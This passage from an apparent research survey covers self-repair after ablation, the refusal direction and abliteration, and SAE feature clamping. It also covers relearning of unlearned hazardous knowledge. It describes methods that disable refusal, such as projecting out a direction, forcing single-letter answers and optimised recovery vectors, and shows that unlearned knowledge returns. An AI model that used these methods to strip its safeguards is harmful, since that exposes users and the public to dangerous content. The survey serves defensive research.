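where $I_{us}$ is the effect of ablating $u$ and $s$ together beyond the sum of their separate effects, and $I_{ust}$ is whatever the three together add beyond all the single and paired effects. The same expansion holds for any number of primaries. Nobody has to measure the terms one by one, so the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. The terms can cancel, however, and a low score doesn't prove that a head is unconnected to the primaries.

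On the Mary and John circuit, the method ranks the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. However, only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads. A simple measure of which heads are active together with the name movers reaches an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. The intact model therefore does contain evidence of real backups, at least for someone who already knows the primary heads.

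To test whether any damage of this size would produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall shift in the output. Removing these control sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

They also checked that the top eight heads compensate for the ablation. After ablating the name movers, they fixed the outputs of those eight heads at their values in the intact model, so that the heads couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they did the same to random heads.

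A final test on this circuit measures incompleteness, which here is the difference between how the whole model and a partial circuit respond to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without the backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen by a cruder ranking, which uses only the first term of the score, reduced it to 0.18, even though freezing those heads removed only 0.03 of the margin. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

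The results outside this circuit are more modest. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated random sequence. They removed the four heads most responsible for the task, then ten more that the method selected. Removing these ten did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads. The average across model families was 6.7 times, compared with 6.9 for a gradient method that uses only the intact model. In twelve further comparisons, covering four groups of heads, the score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

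### Compensation as a fixed opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already opposing it before the ablation. On this account, ablation doesn't switch anything on and only reduces that opposition.

Their main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they set its activity to

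$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a_x - a_{x'})$$

where $a_x$ is its normal activity on the statement, $a_{x'}$ its activity on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint. At a dose of $\lambda=1$ the model is intact, at 0 the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $-1$ it signals the opposite verdict. Ordinary ablation also lands somewhere on this scale, but the data determine where, and the dose differs from prompt to prompt.

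They then measure how much a later component $r$, such as a single neuron, contributes to the right verdict at each dose. Their law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, the fitted values are $\mathrm{own}_r=-0.33$ and $\gamma_r=-0.73$. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at the neutral dose, and raises it by 0.40 when the core signals the opposite. Someone who only compared the intact model with the neutral dose would record 0.73 of compensation from a neuron that opposed the right answer both times.

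Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these counts can't be used to estimate the share of counterweights in a whole model. The size of the slope had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the core's output weights align with the component's input weights, which suggests that part of the pattern can be seen in the weights without running the model.

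To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$ and predicted the results at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They acknowledge that this is all interpolation. A gentle curve through the same three points fitted the new ones considerably better. Beyond $-1$ the responses level off and the law fails. The results are evidence against a sharp switch at one common dose, but each point averages several hundred pairs of statements, and the average could look smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

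They also tested the law on the Mary and John circuit, dosing two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, at $-0.89$. No backup name mover had a slope larger than $0.13$ in magnitude.

### Where the accounts meet and part

On both accounts, ablation can understate how much a component matters, and the capacity to compensate is already in the weights. Gong and colleagues' own data also support a graded response. When they turned down the name movers in four equal steps, the average harm from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

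But a fixed slope doesn't rule out a dormant backup. If $q$ in Gong and colleagues' example can take values between 0 and 1, the backup contributes $1-q$, a straight line with a negative slope. The backup would therefore count as a counterweight even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. The disagreement is about what these components do before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say they oppose the answer, whereas Gong and colleagues say they do little or nothing.

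On the Mary and John task, each description fits some of the heads. Gong and colleagues added up the heads' direct contributions to the margin. The eight backups together contributed $0.57$ in favor of "Mary" before the name movers were removed and $1.68$ afterward, so as a group they were not releasing opposition. The total for the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups rose from $-0.77$ to $+0.39$, a slightly larger gain. These heads include the negative name movers, so reduced opposition is a natural explanation for at least part of that gain.

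Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two effects on the same task. They split the loss of margin $H$ as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the contribution they removed, $R$ is the relief from suppressors (heads that, like the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to), $B$ is the net response of all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. After they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the network restored 0.97 of the margin. Relief supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51. The second figure may itself include some components that eased their opposition, so it is an upper limit on the part played by true backups only if no other components moved the opposite way.

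Studies still disagree about individual heads. Gong and colleagues report that the direct contribution of one backup, head 6 in layer 10, tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were ablated. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish the same head's slope from zero. However, they measured its total effect, including what passes through later components, and left one name mover intact, so both results may be right.

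### Deleting a harmful circuit

Gong and colleagues' results suggest how a developer could delete the heads behind a harmful behaviour. The developer would delete the known heads, search the damaged model for heads that have become more important, and repeat. This requires the initial set of heads to be correct. When the search finds nothing more, the developer knows only that no single remaining head has gained importance on the prompts tested.

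If Ahmad and colleagues are right, deleting every component whose contribution rises would be a mistake, because some of them were suppressing the behaviour, and deleting those from the intact model would make the behaviour stronger. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution repeatedly picked out a negative name mover. Their own score measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a developer who uses it should check whether each head promotes or suppresses the behaviour before removing that head.

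Another option is to remove the core heads while keeping the suppressor heads at full strength. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated heads that copy the name, then fixed the outputs of selected backup heads, or of both backup and suppressor heads, at their values in the intact model.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss of margin | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
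|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model repaired all of the damage, and weaker suppression from the suppressors was almost enough to do this on its own. The large model repaired only a third of the damage, but holding its backups fixed still made the loss much worse. Holding backups fixed is not yet a practical edit, because it requires the intact model's outputs for every prompt.

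The results also suggest that a deletion tested on a small model may not have the same effect on a larger one. Deleting the main circuit did more lasting harm to the behaviour in the large model, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove it. But the backup response was spread across more heads. A single head accounted for 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model, so a complete list of backups would be much harder to compile for the larger model.

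### What small tasks leave open

None of these experiments removed a dangerous capability or a refusal. In the Mary and John task, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. Instructions for growing a virus would draw on knowledge stored in the weights and take hundreds of tokens. Scoring a single token doesn't show whether partial repair would sustain such an answer. Small errors might accumulate until the text was useless, or the model might recover by using its own earlier words.

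The prompts are also too uniform to represent misuse. Most come from fixed templates or random sequences, and the results are averages. None of these studies searched for wordings that would revive an ablated behaviour. The next section covers attempts to suppress the Mary and John behaviour by clamping SAE features, and researchers' searches for ways around the clamp.

Labelled backups are also scarce. Gong and colleagues could check their method against known backups only in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. For a harmful behaviour in a large model, a developer would have no list of known backups and might not even have a reliable set of primary heads.

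Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be an accident of the experiment. This matters a lot for explaining how the intact model works, but it is less reassuring to a developer who permanently deletes a circuit. The edited model will run in that unusual state on every prompt, so any behaviour that survives by accident will still reach users.

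## Experiments that suppress internal activations

Researchers can also suppress a behaviour by changing part of the residual stream while the model runs, without deleting any component. Some remove a single direction from the stream, and others clamp a few SAE features. Much of this work concerns refusal, which developers want to stop attackers from removing.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and compared the residual stream in the two cases. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

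$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

To ablate it, they subtracted from each vector the part that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

After the projection, no activation vector has a component along $\hat r$, and the components orthogonal to $\hat r$ are unchanged. With the direction ablated, the models answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding a multiple of $\hat r$, which researchers call steering, made them refuse harmless ones. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Anyone with the weights can build the projection into them permanently, an edit known as abliteration.

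The same vector is used for every prompt, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. If an edited model's output explains a dangerous procedure, the explanation comes from knowledge that refusal training did not remove.

Ablating the refusal direction leaves most other abilities intact. The main exception is performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating Arditi and colleagues' direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating a direction they found by optimisation lowered it only to 56.7, so some of the damage came from how Arditi and colleagues estimate the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

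### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that meet three conditions. Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

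$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, excluding zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew.

A five-dimensional cone need not mean five mechanisms. Two directions can be perpendicular and still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in the later layers. They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

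Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to come close to this standard and found several that each removed some refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised the attack success rate each time, and ablating four together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not help, which suggests that the independent directions capture separate parts of refusal. However, the researchers trained them all towards the same target answers, which they had produced by ablating the original direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

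Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with a crime, declining to give professional advice and saying that a question was incomplete. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

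Steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect. On a test set where Gemma 2 9B initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, steering raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. For example, a direction drawn from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model wasn't human.

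Any two directions will look alike when a model refuses nearly everything, so comparing them at weaker settings is more informative. Joad and colleagues still found broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts at those settings.

Ablation gave a different picture. They counted how many of the harmful prompts that a model had refused it would now answer:

| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
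|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (lowest to highest) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Ablating the direction for general safety refusals stopped the models from refusing only 2% to 14% of these prompts, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues also report that this ablation made safety refusals collapse. The two results are hard to reconcile unless most of the test prompts were other kinds of request.

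The results for steering and ablation are compatible. Suppose several internal signals feed one decision to refuse, and any of them is enough to trigger it. Strengthening any one causes a refusal, so they look interchangeable under steering. Removing one leaves the others able to cause a refusal, so ablation shows that there are several. Joad and colleagues' analysis of SAE features fits this account. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a topic or style. The mixed direction probably works well because it captures much of the shared core.

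Some of the redundancy may become active only after an ablation. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B for features whose ablation makes the model answer harmful prompts. Of the 110 they found, 77 were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, yet when they ablated only the active features, the number of prompts the model answered fell from about 600 of 861 to 372. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from about 280 to 103. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive features become active once others are ablated, much as backup name movers do. Some of them may instead normally become active after the model starts writing its reply, which a check on the prompt alone would miss.

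### Redundancy in a safeguard

A suppressed capability returns if any of its routes stays open, so a defender has to close them all. If there are five independent routes and each attempt to close one succeeds 90% of the time, all five attempts succeed only 59% of the time. Redundancy helps the defender when an attacker is trying to disable a safeguard, because the safeguard holds if any of its routes still works.

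Ordinary refusal training doesn't seem to create much redundancy, since projecting out a single direction is often enough to disable refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding redundancy deliberately. The method finds a direction whose ablation disables refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, keeping the earlier directions removed each time. The aim is to give the model several directions that can each trigger a refusal on their own.

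*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on longer refusals to spread the refusal signal across the answer. Three models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests after abliteration. According to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, refusal rates in models without this training dropped by 70 to 80 percentage points.

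These figures come from a fixed attack, and an attacker can adapt. Another defence plants a decoy signal so that the attacker estimates the wrong direction, but *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that estimating the direction again restored the attack's success rate to 65%. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer model did not always keep more of its refusal behaviour after such edits.

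Several routes also give little protection if one edit can disable them all, as the mixed direction nearly did in Joad and colleagues' study. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. The two sets shared only 3% to 6% of their combined neurons, yet editing either set was enough to install refusal. This kind of redundancy gives developers many places to put a safeguard, but the result doesn't show that two safeguards installed in the same model would fail independently.

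*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) uses "redundant" to describe components that steering doesn't need, rather than components that can serve as backups. In four models, steering through 28% to 48% of the components reproduced nearly all the effect of steering through all of them, so most of the others were unnecessary. The others could serve as backups only if they could produce refusal on their own, and in two of the models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B, they produced only 18% and 35% of the full effect.

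### Answering with a single letter

A request can also leave the refusal mechanism largely inactive without any edit to the model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models the WMDP questions in their usual multiple-choice form and as open questions without the options. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open questions in most of the ten attempts at each. It almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it had never refused.

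The instruction to reply with just a letter caused the drop in refusals. Llama begins 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but only 1.7% of its other answers, so Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the probability that its reply would begin with that word. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability was about 0.5 when the prompt included the answer options without the instruction. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. A sentence that only described the task as multiple choice had little effect.

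This result alone is weak evidence, because an instruction to output a letter would make "I" an unlikely first word whatever was happening inside the model. The activations are stronger evidence. For open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12. When the same hazardous questions were multiple-choice, it was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, so the internal refusal signal had barely formed.

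Epifantsev and colleagues also ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. These results are evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but "I" regained only about a tenth of its original probability. The ablated heads are also in layers 24 to 31, whereas the correct letter first becomes likely in layers 15 to 18, so the experiment tests a late stage of the competition and doesn't explain why refusal fails to build up earlier. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

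A single-letter answer reveals little, because the person asking has already listed the correct answer among the options. The broader concern is that refusal learned on one form of output may not cover others. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference for requests that a model would carry out through a tool. In every model where ablation broke both kinds of refusal, breaking refusal of tool requests took weaker ablation than breaking refusal in conversation.

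Refusal hardly lowers WMDP scores because the questions are multiple-choice, so a drop after unlearning is unlikely to be caused by refusal alone.

### Clamping features

Developers can suppress knowledge while a model runs by clamping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which means holding them at fixed values. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used this method to make Gemma models fail WMDP's biology questions. Setting biology-related features to zero was ineffective, so they had to hold the features at negative values, which the SAE never assigns on its own. A negative clamp removes a feature's contribution and also adds an opposing signal, so the model may fail the question because of that signal while the knowledge remains.

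Developers can also clamp refusal features at high values to make a model refuse more. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with one feature in Phi-3 Mini, at two strengths:

| Result | No clamp | Weaker clamp | Stronger clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
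| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The refusal figures are from the WildGuard test. The model never refused a question in the knowledge and mathematics tests, so extra refusals don't explain the lower scores there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features are entangled with general abilities. If so, clamping even one feature changes much more than refusal, and clamping more features to block more pathways could weaken general abilities further.

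### Recovery while the clamp stays on

Cui and colleagues tested whether a suppressed behaviour could come back while the clamp was still active. They counted only valid flips, in which the unclamped model showed the behaviour and the clamped model didn't. For each flip, they searched for a small vector $\delta$ that would restore the behaviour when added to the clamped residual stream.

The search could have succeeded by simply turning the clamped features back on. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues required

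$$a_i^{\top}\delta = 0 \quad \text{for every clamped feature } i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction along which the SAE's encoder reads that feature. At each step of the search, they removed any part of the update that broke this rule. The refusal clamp covers several layers, and a change in one layer can alter features in the next. There they used a local linear approximation, which keeps the clamped features close to their set values but not exactly fixed.

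| Test | What the clamp suppressed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | A category that a classifier reads from the activations | 74.9% on average |
| WMDP biology | The correct answer | 90 of 91 |
| Mary and John task | A preference for the right name | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal | A non-refusing answer to a harmful request | 23 of 24 |

Without the constraint, recovery was 81.9% on the probes and complete on the biology questions and the name task. Most recoveries therefore didn't depend on visibly reactivating the clamped features.

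These tests don't all support the same conclusion. Changing a probe's output doesn't show that the model's behaviour would change. On the biology test, Cui and colleagues put each question's four options in all 24 orders and counted each order separately, so the 91 flips could come from as few as four questions. In the refusal test, the clamp makes the model refuse and recovery means that it stops refusing, which is again the failure of a safeguard rather than the return of suppressed knowledge.

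The refusal test is also lenient, because its detector checks whether the reply avoids the usual refusal phrases, which incoherent text can do too. Only 15 of the 24 recovered replies resembled the unclamped model's original answer. On a second set of harmful prompts, all 43 replies counted as non-refusals, but only 19 resembled the originals.

Cui and colleagues split each vector $\delta$ from the 24 refusal cases into parts and added each part back separately to find out which produced the recovery. The part that the SAE leaves unexplained restored a non-refusing answer in 23 cases, changes in the unclamped features in 2, and changes in the clamped features in none. More generally, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that the accuracy of an SAE's reconstruction limits what any study of its features can establish.

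### Finding a route or creating one

Cui and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways to produce the behaviour. But their search optimized for that behaviour, so it may have created the behaviour rather than recovered it. On the biology questions, the search directly raised the probability of the correct letter, and on refusal it optimized for the unclamped model's own answer.

The constraint on $\delta$ addresses only part of this problem, because an SAE can read a feature along one direction and write it along another. Suppose the encoder reads a feature from the first of two coordinates, while the decoder writes it into both. Clamping the feature from 5 to 0 subtracts 5 from each coordinate. If $\delta$ then adds 5 to the second coordinate, it undoes half of the clamp's effect, but the encoder still reads the feature as 0. Measuring how far the clamped features have moved therefore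 wouldn't detect this.

The attribution test has a similar limit. The behaviour disappears even though the clamp leaves the original remainder in place, so that remainder was not enough to sustain it, and the search then added something. Later layers clearly respond to signals that the SAE doesn't describe, but the test doesn't show that the intact model normally uses such signals to decide whether to refuse.

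Cui and colleagues checked whether large vectors were overwhelming the model. On six biology flips, recovery failed at the smallest size limits, worked in four cases at a larger limit, and worked in all six at a still larger limit. On the second set of harmful prompts, the vectors averaged about 5% of the length of the clamped state. These results make wholesale overwriting less likely, but a small optimised vector can still introduce an answer.

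They also varied the number of clamped features. With 5 to 20 features clamped, at least 93% of the suppressed answers returned as non-refusals, so the effect doesn't depend on a very small feature set. With 61 clamped, all 64 suppressed answers returned as non-refusals, but only 8 resembled the originals. Clamping that many features had damaged the model's answers without preventing it from being pushed out of refusal.

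A more informative control would run the same search with an incorrect answer as the target. If the search could make the clamped model choose an incorrect option as easily as the correct one, recovering the correct one would be weak evidence of stored knowledge. Cui and colleagues didn't run this test. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) includes a comparable check in a toy network trained to stop reporting one of its 16 inputs. A recovery method has to detect that input when it is present and report nothing when it is absent, so a method that always reports the input would fail the check.

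Another good control would be to fit one vector on some questions and test it on others. A shared vector couldn't contain the answers to questions it wasn't fitted to, so if it worked on those questions, that would be strong evidence that the model still held the answers. The refusal projection already has this advantage because it is the same for every prompt.

It also matters whether ordinary inputs can produce the altered state. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would weaken one of their independent directions. The text they found did weaken it and overcame refusal in 36% of cases, about as often as ablating the direction. Cui and colleagues' closest comparison used optimised vectors appended to the prompt, which aren't restricted to real words. These also stopped the model from refusing, but they moved the clamped features much further. So there is no evidence yet that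 a user who can only type could follow the recovery path that barely moves the features. Cui and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic for people with full access to a model, not as a practical attack.

The results show that the clamped features aren't a complete bottleneck, as defined earlier, but they don't establish how much of the original behaviour the model could recover unaided.

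Researchers can avoid the problem of planted answers by leaving the clamped model unchanged and testing the same knowledge another way. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* does this with French in Gemma 3. Ablating a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it, and its MMLU score stayed intact. Because no search supplied this comprehension, it must have come from the model itself.

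This shows that producing no French was poor evidence of not knowing the language. It doesn't show that written French could return by another route, because understanding a language and writing it are different abilities. A developer who clamps biology features and tests only whether the model stops giving correct answers would likewise be unsure whether the knowledge is gone. The model might still use it to judge or correct someone else's plan, so the developer would need to test those uses separately.

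## Relearning experiments after unlearning

A clamp doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the original model. Unlearning does change the weights, so the knowledge might be gone. Researchers check by training the unlearned model a little more and measuring how much of the knowledge comes back. It often comes back quickly, but how to interpret this depends on how the unlearning worked and how fast a model without the knowledge would have learned it.

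### How unlearning changes a model

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(x)$ that the model gives to each training text $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$$

Training a model to lower a text's log-probability has no natural endpoint, because log-probability has no lower limit, and it can badly damage the model. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used this training to stop Pythia-70M, a small language model, from reciting texts such as the MIT software licence. The model stopped reciting them, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 191 to about 10,200 on other text.

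Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this collapse. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating this gives the same gradient as before, except that each text now has a weight:

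$$w(x) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a passage whose log-probability has fallen by 50 has a weight of about 0.013, so it has almost no further effect on training. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On Pythia-70M, NPO raised perplexity only to 491. A related method, direct preference optimisation, also trains the model towards a preferred reply such as "I don't know".

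These methods act on the model's predictions. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues proposed together with the WMDP test, acts on its activations. If $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term sends hazardous text to a meaningless place in activation space, and the second holds harmless text where it was. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, report that RMU cut the WMDP accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to guessing. Its general knowledge score on MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 55.3%.

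Dang and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters, using a variant that adds a chosen vector to the activations of hazardous text. In Llama 3 8B, a random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 34.0%. A refusal vector lowered it to 31.8%, but also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%. Since such different targets suppress the knowledge about equally well, the likely cause is that the activations have moved away from the values that later layers normally receive. Deleting particular facts would not produce this pattern. The movement does have to be consistent, because drawing a new random vector at every training step left Zephyr's accuracy at 53.1%.

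During training, Dang and colleagues changed weights in only three early layers, so whatever the later layers store about biology or cybersecurity is still there. They concede that their methods may mask knowledge without erasing it, and report that it can resurface through relearning and targeted attacks.

### Facts for training and facts for testing

The most direct relearning test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the forget set and then question it on the same material. Correct answers may show only that the fine-tuning taught the model the facts again.

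In 2024, researchers found two ways to reverse unlearning without supplying the missing facts. According to Goel and colleagues' summary, Łucki and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples and, separately, by projecting out a single direction while the model ran, much as in the refusal experiments.

Deeb and Roger instead divided the facts into two groups, chosen so that each reveals as little as possible about the other. They had the model unlearn both groups, retrained it on the first, and tested it only on the second. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their years. Knowing that the moon landing took place in 1969 doesn't help a model work out when the Suez crisis was, so if accuracy on the withheld events rises, the model can't have learned the answers from the retraining text. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning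 Against Relearning Attacks*, cite this work for recovery rates above 88%.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, retraining it on 80% of the facts and withholding 20%. The model originally answered 57.6% of the withheld cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and retraining on the other facts raised it to 54.6%, recovering 90% of the loss. Retraining recovered 88% of the loss on dated events and 62% on biology.

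The split ensures that retraining doesn't teach the withheld facts, but retraining may still improve general skills, such as handling the question format or ruling out implausible options. A model that never knew the facts could improve in the same way, so the test needs such a model for comparison.

### One secret in a small network

Rupa and Andy's experiment shows how important that comparison is. They trained a four-layer network with about 810,000 parameters to complete one sentence with a secret, which it did with near certainty. They then edited different parts of the network to suppress the secret, retrained the network directly on the secret, and counted the steps until the secret's probability exceeded 0.9.

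| Part edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| Value matrix in the attention layer | 1 |
| Token embeddings | 2 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| None | 2 |

The step count alone doesn't support Rupa and Andy's conclusion that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. The unedited network, which already knew the secret, took two steps, so a difference of a step or two isn't meaningful. The comparison also lacks a network that had never seen the secret. Such a network might also learn one short string by gradient descent in a few steps.

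In their second, better-controlled test, they retrained the edited network for fifty steps on background text that never contained the secret. The secret's probability stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 in a randomly initialised network given the same training. By this test, the edited network was no closer to producing the secret than a network that had never learned it.

This seems to contradict the finding that harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. One possible reason for the difference is that a large model's facts about cybersecurity rely on many of the same internal mechanisms, which unlearning disrupts. Retraining on related material could then repair those mechanisms for all the facts at once. An arbitrary secret has no related facts, so it could not be restored this way.

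### The never-trained baseline

The proper comparison is a model trained in the same way on the same data, minus the forget set. Ren and colleagues define ideal unlearning as matching the outputs of such a model. For a relearning test, matching before retraining isn't enough. The never-trained model also has to go through the same retraining and the same test, and the evidence of storage is the difference

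$$\Delta = A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never-trained}}$$

where both accuracies come from withheld facts after retraining. Suppose an unlearned model rises from 27% to 55%, and a never-trained one rises from 27% to 35% because it has picked up the format. Stored knowledge then accounts for about 20 of the 28 points. Comparing the two at several stages of retraining would also show whether the unlearned model relearns unusually fast.

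A model that was never trained on a set of facts doesn't score zero on questions about them. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, to compare unlearned models with a small Llama model that never saw 1% of these authors. The Llama model's answers about that 1% still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.414, where 1 means that the wording matches the reference answer and 0 means no overlap, because much of an answer's wording is predictable from the question. If unlearning drives a model's score to zero, the model therefore behaves unlike one that never learned the facts, which is a sign of suppression.

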